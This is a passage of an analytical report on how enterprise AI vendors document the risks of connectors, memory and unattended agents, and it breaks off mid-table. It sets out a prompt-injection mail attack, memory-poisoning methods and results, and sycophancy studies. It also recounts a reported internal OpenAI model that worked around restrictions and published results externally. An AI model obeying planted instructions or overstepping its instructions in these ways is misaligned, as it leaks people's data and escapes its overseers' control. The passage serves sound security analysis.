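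The help article confirms that approval is a setting. In November, OpenAI listed four options for connectors in ordinary ChatGPT conversations:

| Setting | What ChatGPT may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing |
| Allow read actions | Read information |
| Allow low-risk actions | Take actions that the system treats as low-risk; others may need approval, or ChatGPT may refuse them |
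| Allow all actions | Take any available action |

An administrator can't normally choose the last option for the whole workspace, but it is available for some individual connectors. OpenAI warns that the option carries elevated risk.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) show that approval settings arrived on June 8, the same month as the whitepaper, so a later change to the product doesn't fully explain the conflict. The default, "Important actions", let ChatGPT read without asking and required approval only for changes that might have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. By July 22, the options in OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* included "Never ask".

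The two accounts can be partly reconciled if OpenAI uses "external write actions" to mean only actions that have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT. The default settings would then match the promise on page 22, or come close. The word "always" on page 15 would still be inaccurate if customers could turn off approval for a custom connector, and the documents don't make clear whether they can.

For the mail attack, the default matters more than the most permissive setting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes "Allow low-risk actions" as the default unless another policy overrides it, and lists sending an email first among the actions that may need additional review. So the assistant would probably read both messages without asking, then stop before sending the new hire's details to the outsider. Under "Allow all actions", the employee might never see a request for approval.

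OpenAI explains what makes an action risky, but not how the system decides in a particular case or how often it is wrong, so an administrator can say only what it will probably do. For example, an employee might email a lunch invitation to a colleague or a home address to a stranger. If the system treats both emails as high-risk, employees will see a lot of approval requests and may stop reading them. If it tries to tell them apart, it may misjudge the email containing the address.

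OpenAI prevents employees from removing this protection on their own. Personal users can sometimes choose "Always allow" when a request appears, but OpenAI doesn't offer that as a lasting permission in managed workspaces, where only an administrator can loosen the rules that far.

### What changed after June

The clearest conflict concerns synced connectors, which copied and indexed a company's files in advance. They appear on more than ten pages of the whitepaper, with diagrams of how an employee or an administrator sets them up, all of which is now obsolete. OpenAI stopped accepting new individual connections on August 10 and disabled the existing ones on August 14. That month, it advised customers who still needed synced files from Google Drive to set up the administrator-managed version, which it then retired on October 16.

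With the end of syncing, OpenAI no longer needs to keep a standing index of a company's files, which an intruder could have stolen and which could lag behind a change in permissions by up to an hour. But this has little effect on prompt injection, because the remaining live connectors can still bring an attacker's text to the model and, unlike the synced ones, can also take actions.

Another change affects anyone who has to investigate an attack. In the October 12 version of its help page on connected apps, OpenAI told customers that it logged all app calls. By October 23, it had changed this to say that coverage depends on the connector, the product and the workspace's configuration. In November, it told administrators to confirm each connector's coverage before relying on the logs. OpenAI may have corrected a statement that was never quite accurate, or it may have added connectors that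 it doesn't log. Either way, a company that chose its connectors because of the earlier statement would have to check them again.

A third conflict concerns a setting called "Manage domains". The help article says it controls which accounts employees may connect, for example only those ending in the company's own domain. On page 21 of the whitepaper, OpenAI misleadingly describes it as a way to restrict "external calls to approved domains", which sounds as if it would stop the assistant from contacting a stranger. An employee with a legitimate company account could still be the victim of the mail attack. The whitepaper describes the setting correctly 23 pages later, in its setup advice.

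OpenAI has also relaxed its rule about who can add a custom connector, or at least its description of the rule. The whitepaper limits this to workspace owners and administrators, so that ordinary employees can't add unvetted software by accident. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can let selected members add them too. The change is modest because an administrator still has to grant permission, but the restriction now depends on the administrator's choices.

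Readers can't fairly expect a long whitepaper to keep up with every product update. OpenAI prints the month on the whitepaper's cover and provides newer details in its help pages. The contradiction over approval is harder to excuse because it appeared in the June edition.

### Work left to the administrator

The connector documents divide responsibility among four parties:

| Party | Main duties |
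|---|---|
| OpenAI | Train models to resist planted instructions, block suspicious links, monitor activity, encrypt data, and disable malicious custom connectors |
| The customer's administrator | Choose connectors and permitted actions, decide when ChatGPT must ask, vet custom connectors, monitor for prompt injection, and save logs |
| The employee | Connect her account and check requests for approval |
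| The outside developer | Ask for no more access than necessary and prepare for malicious input |

This division makes sense because only the customer knows which mailboxes contain sensitive material and which outside domains belong to real partners. OpenAI can't decide whether a hospital and a design agency should have the same rules. Cloud companies have long divided security work with their customers in a similar way.

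Some of these duties require information that administrators don't have. When a company uses Developer Mode, OpenAI expects administrators to monitor for prompt injection. The whitepaper doesn't explain what a successful injection looks like in the logs, or how many attempts a company should expect. The mail attack would be hard to spot because its log entries would look like normal work.

The logs are better suited to investigation than to prevention. OpenAI aims to make 99% of entries available within 30 minutes, by which time the message has already been sent. It keeps the log files for 30 days and can't reconstruct older ones, so customers have to save them regularly. OpenAI's sample entry for a completed search lists the titles and links of the documents found, but not their text. If a mail search produced a similar entry, an investigator would have to open the original messages to find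 the planted instructions.

OpenAI's checklist also omits the most informative test an administrator could run, which is to plant a harmless instruction in an email and see whether the assistant follows it. The checklist recommends starting with a pilot group whose members have different levels of access. They enter the same requests and confirm that each person sees only what they should, which tests whether permissions work. In *Security & Privacy*, OpenAI tells plugin developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers, and it could reasonably give administrators the same advice.

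When an administrator enables all of a connector's read and write actions, OpenAI also selects a setting that turns on new actions automatically, so she has to keep checking for actions she hasn't reviewed. On June 19, for example, OpenAI announced new Slack actions, including file uploads, although some needed separate approval on Slack's side. She can change the setting to review new actions first. OpenAI lists administrator approval of new or modified actions among its safety measures for custom connectors, and it could apply the same rule to standard connectors, at least for write actions.

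Plugins, which bundle connectors with instructions and other components, need even more review. In Codex, a plugin can include scripts that run at set moments, such as before the assistant uses a tool. OpenAI recommends checking which commands these scripts run, which passwords or keys they need, and which outside addresses they contact. It also warns that the controls for custom connectors in ChatGPT don't directly apply to Codex on a programmer's machine. The advice is clear and specific, but following it takes technical staff.

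Small companies may not have such staff, and they also get fewer controls. In ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller teams, OpenAI turns connectors on by default. Administrators can switch a connector off for everyone, but they can't restrict it to particular roles. Only eligible Enterprise and Edu customers can get the compliance logs. For Google Drive, the newer actions in Docs, Sheets and Slides are off by default in Enterprise and Edu but on by default in Business. Smaller customers are therefore more likely to have a connector running before anyone has assessed it.

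Since June, some Enterprise workspaces have had useful new controls that let an administrator block whole shared drives or exclude Outlook messages with chosen sensitivity labels. If the company had labeled the message about the new hire as confidential and excluded that label, the assistant couldn't have opened it. The attacker's message would still have gotten through, because it came from outside and wouldn't have had the label. The help article states such limits precisely, for instance that the Outlook control doesn't separately check the labels inside attached files.

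### Answers to the six questions

The whitepaper and the November help article answer the six questions unevenly:

| Question | Whitepaper, June 2026 | Help article, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What can the system newly do? | Mostly answered, with reading and writing separated, but partly out of date | Mostly answered, with current settings and their limits |
| Who could come to harm, and how? | Partly answered: planted instructions, data theft, model mistakes and misleading interfaces | Names prompt injection and third-party risk, with no account of how an attack would work |
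| What did OpenAI test, and who did it? | Mentions artificial attacks, but no test set or testers | Mentions testing, with no details |
| What were the results? | Claims greater resistance, with no figures | None |
| How much does each safeguard help? | Lists safeguards without measuring them | Lists safeguards without measuring them |
| What risk remains, and why release? | Implies that risk remains, with no explanation of the decision | States that risk remains, with no estimate or explanation |

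The partial answer to the second question in OpenAI's whitepaper covers risks to the customer, its employees and its data, but not harm to people like the new hire. The whitepaper also doesn't examine how connectors work in combination. A document in one service might contain planted instructions, while a second connector supplies private data and a third sends it out. An administrator who reviewed each connector separately could miss that path.

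OpenAI could fill in the fourth and fifth rows without writing a separate risk report. It already offers four approval settings and a way to restrict recipients. An on-and-off comparison like the one in its biology tests would show administrators how much each one helps. It would also show how many unnecessary approval requests employees face, which is the main drawback of the stricter settings.

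Without such figures, the administrator has to accept a risk she can't estimate. In healthcare-related workspaces, she may see a warning about protected health information when she enables a connector, and she has to select "I understand and accept these risks" to continue. OpenAI says this acknowledgment doesn't authorize the connector to process that information.

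## What do vendors' memory documents say about risk?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft tell business customers a fair amount about what their assistants remember and how to delete it. None of their memory pages warns that an outsider could plant a false memory or that an assistant might become more agreeable as it learns about its user. The pages also don't include any test results.

### What the assistants remember

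Memory now draws on much more than what users ask an assistant to remember. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Google's *Configure personalization and memory* says that memory in Gemini Enterprise, an assistant that works across a company's systems, can take in "insights" from email, calendars and documents. Microsoft uses Teams chats, Outlook emails, meeting transcripts and connectors to personalize Microsoft 365 Copilot. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a narrower set of sources, the user's chats and the tasks she gives to Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegated work.

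The main terms for business customers are these:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini Enterprise | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Depends on the workspace; newest version off in regulated ones | Off until an owner turns it on | On | On |
| Who can turn it off | Users and workspace owners | Users and owners | Administrators; users can only limit what it uses | Users and administrators |
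| How long memories last | No period given for saved memories; logs of deleted ones stay up to 30 days | Until someone deletes them, even after the chat expires; Anthropic also says the chat retention policy applies | Not stated | Saved memories stay until someone deletes them |
| Can administrators see them? | Yes, in Enterprise, through a compliance tool | Only in data exports | Not stated | Yes, except custom instructions |
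| Can administrators delete them? | In Business, turning memory off deletes saved ones | Only by turning memory off for everyone | Not stated | Yes |
| Do they train models? | Not by default | Not covered on the memory page | Not covered on the memory page | Microsoft says it uses communications data solely for that user's tools |

OpenAI and Microsoft both warn that deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it. In the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from Claude's memory summary. In the new version, which saves separate topics as the user chats, the related entries stay until someone deletes them, even after the conversation expires. Anthropic also says that it retains memory in accordance with the organization's chat retention policy, but it doesn't reconcile the two statements.

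Microsoft is unusually frank about what administrators can't do. Copilot's memories are stored in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, and the retention rules a company sets elsewhere don't apply to them, so the memories remain even if the company deletes Copilot chats after three months. Administrators can't restrict what kinds of information Copilot remembers, and the audit log doesn't record memory actions. Administrators can search for memories and delete them, but Microsoft files memories under the same item type as the employee's contacts, so an administrator has to know which folder to look in.

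Anthropic gives employees more privacy from their employer. Owners can't view or edit an individual's memories directly, although they can export them. Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion unless the organization allows it and the employee opts in. It never saves certain details, including government ID numbers and criminal history. These are good protections against an assistant remembering too much about someone, but they don't address whether its memories are accurate.

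Google's administrator controls for memory vary by product. Gemini Enterprise administrators have a single switch, which Google's *Manage web app features* lists as "Enable memory and customization". In Google Workspace, employees can store custom instructions that Gemini follows in several apps. When Google extended these instructions to Gmail, Drive, Chat, Slides and Sheets in September, it told administrators in *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) that "There is no admin control for this feature." The separate Gemini app keeps conversation history for 18 months by default. According to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, administrators can change that to 3 or 36 months, or turn history off, but the page describes no separate setting for memory.

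### Memory that reaches connectors and agents

In its business whitepaper, OpenAI treats memory's influence on connector requests as a privacy matter and stresses how little the connected service learns. But this influence matters more for security than the retention periods do, because a false memory could change what the assistant does, for instance by supplying the wrong address for a message.

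OpenAI introduced shared agents, called workspace agents, in April 2026. Its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that an agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT but one memory for each channel in Slack, and that it doesn't combine the two. This separation stops a private ChatGPT conversation from surfacing in Slack. But a false memory that enters through one person's request in a Slack channel could affect the answers everyone else in that channel gets.

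The overview also describes log entries, which Microsoft doesn't offer, for each time an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory. An investigator could use them to work out when a bad memory was written. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) says that the record Enterprise owners can get through the Compliance API, a tool for retrieving workspace data, also includes memories.

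A smaller company can also receive an employee's old memories when she joins its ChatGPT Business workspace and merges her personal account into it. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* confirms that the merge transfers her memories. The merge is irreversible. OpenAI doesn't suggest reviewing the memories first, though some could be years old and come from websites or documents the company would never have approved.

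### How a planted memory works

A sample memory on Google's memory page shows what an attacker might want. An employee asks Gemini Enterprise to remember that a colleague should review all new proposals for a project, and the assistant saves the colleague's email address. If an outsider got the assistant to save their own address instead, a proposal the employee asked it to send for review weeks later would go to the outsider.

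For that to happen, the assistant first has to read the attacker's text, perhaps in an email or a shared document. The text then has to become a memory, either because the model follows a hidden instruction to save it or because an automatic process picks it up while summarizing. Finally, the assistant has to retrieve the memory in a later conversation and act on it.

The last stage makes this worse than an ordinary prompt injection. The hostile email is no longer in the model's context, so a filter that checks incoming text for instructions may find nothing. The assistant may also treat the memory as something the user told it. The memory can remain even if she deletes the email.

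Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated the attack on the consumer version of Gemini in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025). He hid instructions in a document that told Gemini to save false facts about the user once the user replied with a word such as "yes". The delay helped because Gemini was more likely to use its memory tool when responding to the user than when reading an untrusted document. Gemini then saved, among other things, that the user was 102 years old. Google judged the likelihood and impact to be low. The demonstration proves that the attack was possible at the time, but not how often it would work.

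*A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong et al., 2025) tested an attack on agents that store records of past tasks and look up similar ones as examples. The attacker was an ordinary user who could only ask questions, and whose records went into a memory shared with other users. In a medical-records agent, for example, the attacker's questions led the agent to write down reasoning that replaced one patient's ID with another's. The attacker gradually shortened the prompts that produced this reasoning until the stored record looked like the answer to a normal question. A later user who asked about the first patient could then get the second patient's data. The attacker succeeded in storing the bad records more than 95% of the time, and the later attack worked about 70% of the time.

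Those rates probably overstate the danger in normal use. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on a medical-records agent, using three fairly small models. The attack was much less effective when the memory already held legitimate records, because the bad records competed with good ones. They also tried filters that scored how trustworthy each memory was, but a filter could reject every entry if set too strictly and let subtle attacks through if set too loosely.

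Neither study tested the four vendors' products. ChatGPT and Claude keep memories separately for each user, so one employee can't poison another's memories just by asking questions. An outsider would have to attack through content the assistant reads, as Rehberger did. The shared memory in a Slack channel is closer to what Dong and colleagues attacked, although an outsider would still need a way to get text into the channel.

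Email is the easiest route into an assistant's memory for an outsider, and at least two vendors build memories from it. Gemini Enterprise extracts information from connected mailboxes. Copilot's communication memory feature summarizes emails, chats and transcripts and is on by default for licensed users, according to itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a repost of a notice to administrators. Anyone who can email an employee may therefore be able to influence what the assistant remembers about her work. A sensible extraction process might discard anything that looks like an instruction. The vendors could test this fairly easily by sending hostile emails to test accounts and checking what ends up in memory.

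### What an employee or administrator could notice

Claude's memory is the easiest for an employee to inspect. Anthropic says everything Claude remembers appears in a list of topics that she can read, edit or delete, so she should be able to see a false entry. But Anthropic doesn't log individual members' edits to memory, which makes it harder for an administrator to reconstruct what happened.

ChatGPT has a memory summary and a "Sources" panel that can show which chat, file or email influenced an answer. OpenAI cautions that the summary leaves things out and that the panel may not show every factor, so an employee who finds nothing suspicious in either can't rule out a planted memory. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again doesn't delete the source, so it would be the wrong remedy for a planted memory.

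Communication memory in Copilot links to its sources, so an odd memory that came from a stranger's email would stand out. Gemini Enterprise lets employees view their saved memories, but Google doesn't explain how they can review what the assistant has inferred from their mail.

These tools depend on someone having a reason to look. None of the memory pages describes what a planted memory looks like or tells administrators to check for one. Even suggesting that they look for remembered email addresses outside the company's domain would help with the proposal example. That check wouldn't catch a memory that favors one supplier over another, and some companies have already tried to plant memories of that kind.

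### Agreeableness and accuracy

Memory can also distort answers even when every entry is true and nobody has attacked the system. An assistant that knows a manager has spent months on a plan and is proud of it may be less likely to tell her that the plan is bad. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

The best direct evidence comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2025), which collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without them. Models tended to agree with the user more when they had the conversations. Memory profiles, short summaries of what a model has learned about someone, had the largest effect, with a reported 45% increase in agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

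Some of the increase may have little to do with knowing the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic when given artificial conversations that didn't come from the user. A vendor measuring the effect of memory would therefore need to test with memory on, with memory off, and with irrelevant text of similar length.

In the same study, models reflected users' own viewpoints more only where they could accurately infer those viewpoints from the conversations. This is partly reassuring, because an assistant that has seen only an employee's spreadsheets may have little to mirror. The sample was small, the models date from 2025, and the results varied by model, so the 45% figure isn't a good estimate for any product on sale now, but it is large enough that a vendor should check its own product.

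Evidence on accuracy is thinner. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), Fang and colleagues tested the emotional understanding of 15 models by attaching different user profiles to the same questions, whose correct answers didn't depend on who was asking. Several of the stronger models interpreted the emotions more accurately when the profile described a socially advantaged person. This shows that irrelevant facts about a user can change the quality of an answer, but it is weak evidence on whether memory makes an assistant worse at summarizing a contract.

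Memory can also make answers more accurate, which is the main reason to have it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which the user can correct once for all later conversations. A mistake in memory would also carry into later conversations until someone corrected it. In the reposted notice, Microsoft warns that Copilot's summaries of communications may occasionally be inaccurate. This is the closest any of the four comes to naming an accuracy problem, and it concerns errors in the memory itself, not how a correct memory affects answers.

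To find out whether memory is making an assistant sycophantic, an employee has to compare answers, because the list of memories may contain no bad entry. This is fairly easy in ChatGPT, where she can start a temporary chat, select "Unpersonalized" and ask the same question again. If the assistant praises her plan in one chat and finds serious faults in the other, memory may be the cause, but answers also vary by chance, so she should repeat the test several times. OpenAI recommends unpersonalized chats for privacy and doesn't mention this use.

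### The six questions for each vendor

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the system newly do? | Mostly answered, including effects on web searches and connectors | Mostly answered, including use in Cowork | Mostly answered, with examples | Partly answered; the admin pages concentrate on storage and control |
| Who could come to harm, and how? | Notes that sensitive details may appear in memory | Covers sensitive topics | Not answered | Notes that summaries may be inaccurate |
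| What did the vendor test, and who did it? | Not answered | Mentions "evaluations", with no details | Not answered | Not answered |
| What were the results? | None | None | None | None |
| How much does each safeguard help? | Describes controls without measuring them | Describes controls without measuring them | Describes controls without measuring them | Describes controls without measuring them |
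| What risk remains, and why release? | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |

Anthropic's entry under testing is based on one sentence, in which the company says it applies safeguards and conducts evaluations "to help keep users safe". The sentence comes just before the passage on sensitive topics, so the evaluations may cover privacy or users' wellbeing rather than planted memories.

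Two vendors restrict memory for some customers. OpenAI turns its improved memory off by default in healthcare and other regulated workspaces. It also tells customers not to enter protected health information when using the feature, because its agreement on handling such data doesn't cover it. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organizations with HIPAA, public-sector or custom data-retention agreements. These restrictions are useful, but they follow contract terms, and a law firm or bank without such an agreement might have just as much to lose from a planted memory.

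OpenAI's agents are the clearest case of a missing explanation. The company left memory out of ChatGPT agent at launch because of prompt injection, but nine months later it launched workspace agents with both memory and connectors. The security overview for those agents covers memory's scope and log entries but doesn't mention prompt injection. OpenAI may have found better defenses since then, or decided that separating memory by user and channel was enough. An administrator can't tell which from the overview, or whether OpenAI tested the combination.

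## What do the documents say about features that act without supervision?

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that can work for hours without supervision. Their documents for administrators are fairly precise about missing logs, missing audits and data to keep away from the agent. The companies explain much less about how an agent might go beyond its task. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of a model doing that, but in a general safety post rather than in its guidance for business customers.

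### Workspace agents and shared connections

OpenAI's workspace agents can start work without an employee present. The employee who builds an agent can schedule it to run or have it respond to every message in a Slack channel. Other software can also start the agent, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* (the latest copy found is from June 2026). That software can't retrieve the agent's answer through the same route, so someone has to look elsewhere to see what the agent did.

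Some of the tasks OpenAI suggests for these agents involve reading text written by strangers. OpenAI's launch post describes an agent that monitors public forums for product feedback, another that researches sales inquiries and drafts replies, and a third that checks vendors for sanctions exposure and financial trouble. A vendor in financial trouble would have a reason to hide instructions for the agent on its website.

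Slack creates a further problem with permissions. When an employee runs an agent in ChatGPT, it can use her own connection to the mail service, so it can open only what she can open. OpenAI's security overview says that an agent in Slack can't pause to let each person log in, so it generally relies on a shared connection or one the builder configured. If a recruiter connects her own mailbox, colleagues in the channel could ask the agent about the new hire and receive details they have no right to see, even without an attacker or a mistake by the model.

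OpenAI warns builders about this several times on the help page. It recommends a service account, which is created for software instead of a person, with no more access than the job requires. If builders use a personal account anyway, OpenAI advises them to limit the agent to a trusted channel of company employees. These warnings are among the clearest in OpenAI's business documents because they explain who could see what, and why.

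### Who can switch off approval

By default, a workspace agent needs a person's approval before it takes a write action, but the builder can change that. OpenAI's help page lists "Never ask" as an option for some apps, along with custom settings for particular actions.

This gives the builder more power than an employee has in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where only an administrator can loosen the rules that far. Neither the overview nor the help page describes a way for administrators to lock the approval default for agents. Administrators can decide who may build and publish agents, and they can disable a write action. But if they allow the action, anyone permitted to build agents may be able to remove the approval step.

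Administrators have one protection that doesn't depend on the builder. Their parameter constraints, such as the restriction on outgoing mail, apply to the whole workspace. Builders can also constrain their own agents by describing a restriction in ordinary language, which the software turns into a rule for them to review. OpenAI acknowledges that these builder-made rules restrict what the agent may request, but not what the connected service returns. For example, a ban on searching for the word "confidential" wouldn't keep out an email that contains it.

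The documents don't cover what happens when a scheduled agent needs approval overnight. It might wait, give up or notify the builder, so it isn't clear that anyone would be asked. A builder who wants a report finished by morning therefore has a practical reason to choose "Never ask". Even a person who is present may approve a bad request. In Slack, the approver might be whoever called the agent, and that person may know little about the mailbox it is using.

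### What the overview leaves out

The security overview is 13 pages and dated April 29, 2026. It omits prompt injection and contains no test results or error rates. OpenAI does not appear to have published a later edition.

OpenAI already knew about prompt injection. Seven weeks before the overview's date, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving someone into cooperating. The overview reasonably links to the *App Security Whitepaper*, which has two paragraphs on prompt injection and in which OpenAI says it continuously monitors for it. But those paragraphs are about connectors in general, and fewer people watch a scheduled agent with a shared mailbox than watch an ordinary conversation.

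In the overview, OpenAI comes closest to the subject when it advises administrators to decide, before a broad rollout, how they will review, approve and reverse an agent's changes and respond to incidents. This is good advice, but a company will struggle to follow it without examples of what goes wrong. Administrators can easily reverse a wrong entry in a spreadsheet, for instance, but not an email to a stranger.

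OpenAI says administrators can retrieve the full configuration of every agent, a record of each change to it and a trace of every run. After an incident, an investigator could use these logs to find out when a builder turned off approval and what the agent did next.

### Atlas

OpenAI gave a much blunter warning about Atlas, the browser it released in October 2025. *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* told business customers, "Do not use Atlas with regulated, confidential, or production data." It said that Atlas was in beta, outside the scope of OpenAI's SOC 2 and ISO attestations, and not covered by the existing security and compliance commitments for ChatGPT Enterprise. Atlas sent no logs to the Compliance API, and data such as browsing history and agent activity might fall outside a customer's retention and deletion rules.

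The default settings didn't fit well with OpenAI's advice not to use Atlas with confidential or production data. Atlas was off by default for Enterprise customers but on for every ChatGPT Business workspace, without an administrator having to agree. Most employees who log in to a work site will see confidential or production data within minutes, so a small company whose administrator never read the advice could easily have used Atlas with that data.

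OpenAI wrote only a few sentences there about the browser's agent. It told customers to review the agent with their security team "if agent behavior introduces new risk", but didn't say what those risks might be, and the page doesn't mention prompt injection. Yet OpenAI had discussed that danger at length in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), where it wrote that as the browser agent becomes more useful, it also becomes "a higher-value target" for attackers. The people deciding whether to enable Atlas at work needed that information as much as anyone. If they turned the agent off in Atlas, they also lost it in ChatGPT, because one switch controlled both.

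Atlas no longer exists. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on August 9. By November 13, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, a list of help pages for those customers, had no entry for it. The enterprise page still listed the exclusions in July, so OpenAI's audits probably never covered Atlas during the less than ten months it was available.

The warning disappeared when OpenAI discontinued Atlas, but the browser's abilities moved into ChatGPT and Codex. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI also recommends as the replacement for ChatGPT agent, was off for Enterprise customers during a two-week preview and then on by default. On September 3, OpenAI added controls that Atlas had lacked, which let administrators set rules for which websites the browser may use, restrict uploads and downloads, and decide how long a site approval lasts.

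Another addition makes the mail attack easier to start: since August 25, a new Gmail message can trigger a task in ChatGPT Work. The original attack began only when the employee asked the assistant to go through her mail, but with a trigger, the outsider's message can start the run. OpenAI sensibly keeps this permission off by default. Its release note explains how to enable the feature and share these tasks, and it excludes protected health information in healthcare workspaces. It doesn't mention that an outsider's email might contain instructions.

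### Claude Cowork

Anthropic's Cowork can read, edit and create files on an employee's computer, browse the web and use connectors. Anthropic launched it without the central records that many organizations require, then added some of them during 2026. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Release notes*, and the February warning from a university that quoted it.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
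|---|---|
| January 12 | Anthropic releases Cowork as a research preview for individual subscribers on its Max plan |
| By February | Anthropic warns organizations that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports don't capture Cowork activity |
| February 25 | Cowork can run tasks on a schedule |
| April 9 | Cowork becomes generally available, with access controls by role for Enterprise customers |
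| July 7 | Cowork starts to reach web and mobile, where scheduled tasks can run with no device online |
| July 7 or later | Anthropic adds Cowork to its Compliance API, in beta, for Enterprise customers |
| By November 23 | The warning about regulated workloads no longer appears on Anthropic's page for organizations |

The Compliance API step has no exact date because Anthropic's announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, is undated. The announcement covers Cowork on web and mobile, so it probably appeared no earlier than July 7. For more than four months, then, Cowork could run scheduled tasks that left no record in the Compliance API.

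Customers had some visibility during that time. *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, Anthropic's April announcement, says customers' monitoring tools can receive a stream of Cowork events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. The events include which files Cowork read or changed, and whether a person or the system approved each action. The approval records are useful for unattended work because a security team can count the actions that no person approved. But Anthropic says the stream doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes.

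The new Compliance API records are more complete. They contain the prompts, responses and content of calls to connectors and the web, so an investigator should be able to read what an agent sent to an outsider.

Several gaps remained on November 23, according to the page on which Anthropic describes Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans:

- When Cowork runs on an employee's computer, it stores the history there, outside Anthropic's usual retention rules. Enterprise administrators can retrieve this history but can't delete it centrally.
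- A company can run its own security software inside Cowork's virtual machine on the employee's computer, but this doesn't cover sessions in the cloud.
- For customers with a health-data agreement, that agreement covers only sessions in the desktop app, and only after they apply a special configuration.

Anthropic offers the Compliance API coverage only to Enterprise customers, so Team customers have to rely on the event stream. The February warning also applied to audit logs and data exports, and Anthropic doesn't say on the November page whether either now includes Cowork. A company that depends on either would need to ask Anthropic whether it does.

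Anthropic is more direct about prompt injection than OpenAI was in its workspace agents overview. Anthropic says Cowork has "unique risks" because it acts on its own and has internet access. It also says the risk of an attack is "non-zero" despite model training and filters, but doesn't give a figure.

Anthropic also advises users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions. This works when an employee is watching a task, but Anthropic promotes Cowork in the cloud partly for its ability to keep working after she closes her laptop. Anthropic doesn't explain how she should monitor a task that runs while she is asleep.

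The approval settings also allow unattended work. Members can use an "Automatically approve" mode unless an owner turns it off. Anthropic is making it the default for new tasks on Team plans, while most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval. The default is stricter for write actions through connectors, where a member must approve each tool once per task. If that approval lasts for the rest of the task, as the wording suggests, an employee who lets Cowork send one routine email may also have approved the message to the attacker.

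Restricting Cowork's network access wouldn't reliably stop that message either. Anthropic says those restrictions don't apply to connectors, web search or its tool for fetching web pages. It does separately limit the fetching tool to search results and addresses the user has shared.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Most of these warnings are about what a company can record, audit, keep or delete. They matter a lot to a compliance officer, because a company may have a legal duty to produce records however the agent behaves. A few warnings concern the agent's behavior, mainly Anthropic's passage on prompt injection and OpenAI's advice to builders about data leaks. None of the documents describes an agent that oversteps its instructions when nobody has attacked it.

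OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model trained to work on hard problems for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case, it published results outside the company after being told to share them only internally. OpenAI's tests before the internal release had not caught this behavior.

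OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low severity and restored limited access.

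OpenAI's post argues that each step in a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. This applies directly to the approval settings in the admin documents, because a person asked for approval usually sees one action, such as a request to share a file. She may not know that the agent has already spent an hour working around a restriction to get that file. An administrator could look for this in the traces of workspace agent runs, but only afterward, unless her company builds its own monitor.

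The post supports only limited conclusions. The incidents involved an internal model, so they don't show how often ChatGPT Work or a workspace agent would behave this way. OpenAI didn't report how many incidents there were or how many the new monitor missed, and it graded their severity itself. It could also fairly object that including these incidents in a customer's setup guide would mislead readers, since the guide covers a different product.

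Still, the general lesson that approving actions one at a time may not be enough for long tasks applies to any agent that runs for hours. OpenAI published the post three days before it announced that ChatGPT Work was on by default for Enterprise customers, but the release note for that change doesn't mention the lesson. OpenAI could have added a short paragraph there to explain it to administrators and tell them whether the new monitor was part of the product.

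### A plain warning or a system card

A plain warning against a particular use can help a buyer more than a system card. In February 2026, for example, Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* told staff and students that the university had switched Cowork off for everyone. The university's most serious concern was the lack of central records, and the document quoted Anthropic's advice to organizations that need audit trails: "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads."

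The university could act on that sentence immediately. It couldn't have decided from an attack success rate of 5%, or even 0.5%, in a system card whether it could let an agent handle student records without an audit trail. The warning also protected it against failures nobody had thought to test. System cards are also hard to use. OpenAI published data-theft scores in its card for ChatGPT agent, but an administrator would still have had to work out what they meant for her company with all the other safeguards in place.

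The weakness of such a warning shows once the vendor withdraws it. Syracuse gave six reasons for keeping Cowork off, and Anthropic had dealt with them very unevenly by November:

| Syracuse's concern, February 2026 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No audit log or Compliance API coverage | Compliance API coverage in beta for Enterprise; audit logs not mentioned |
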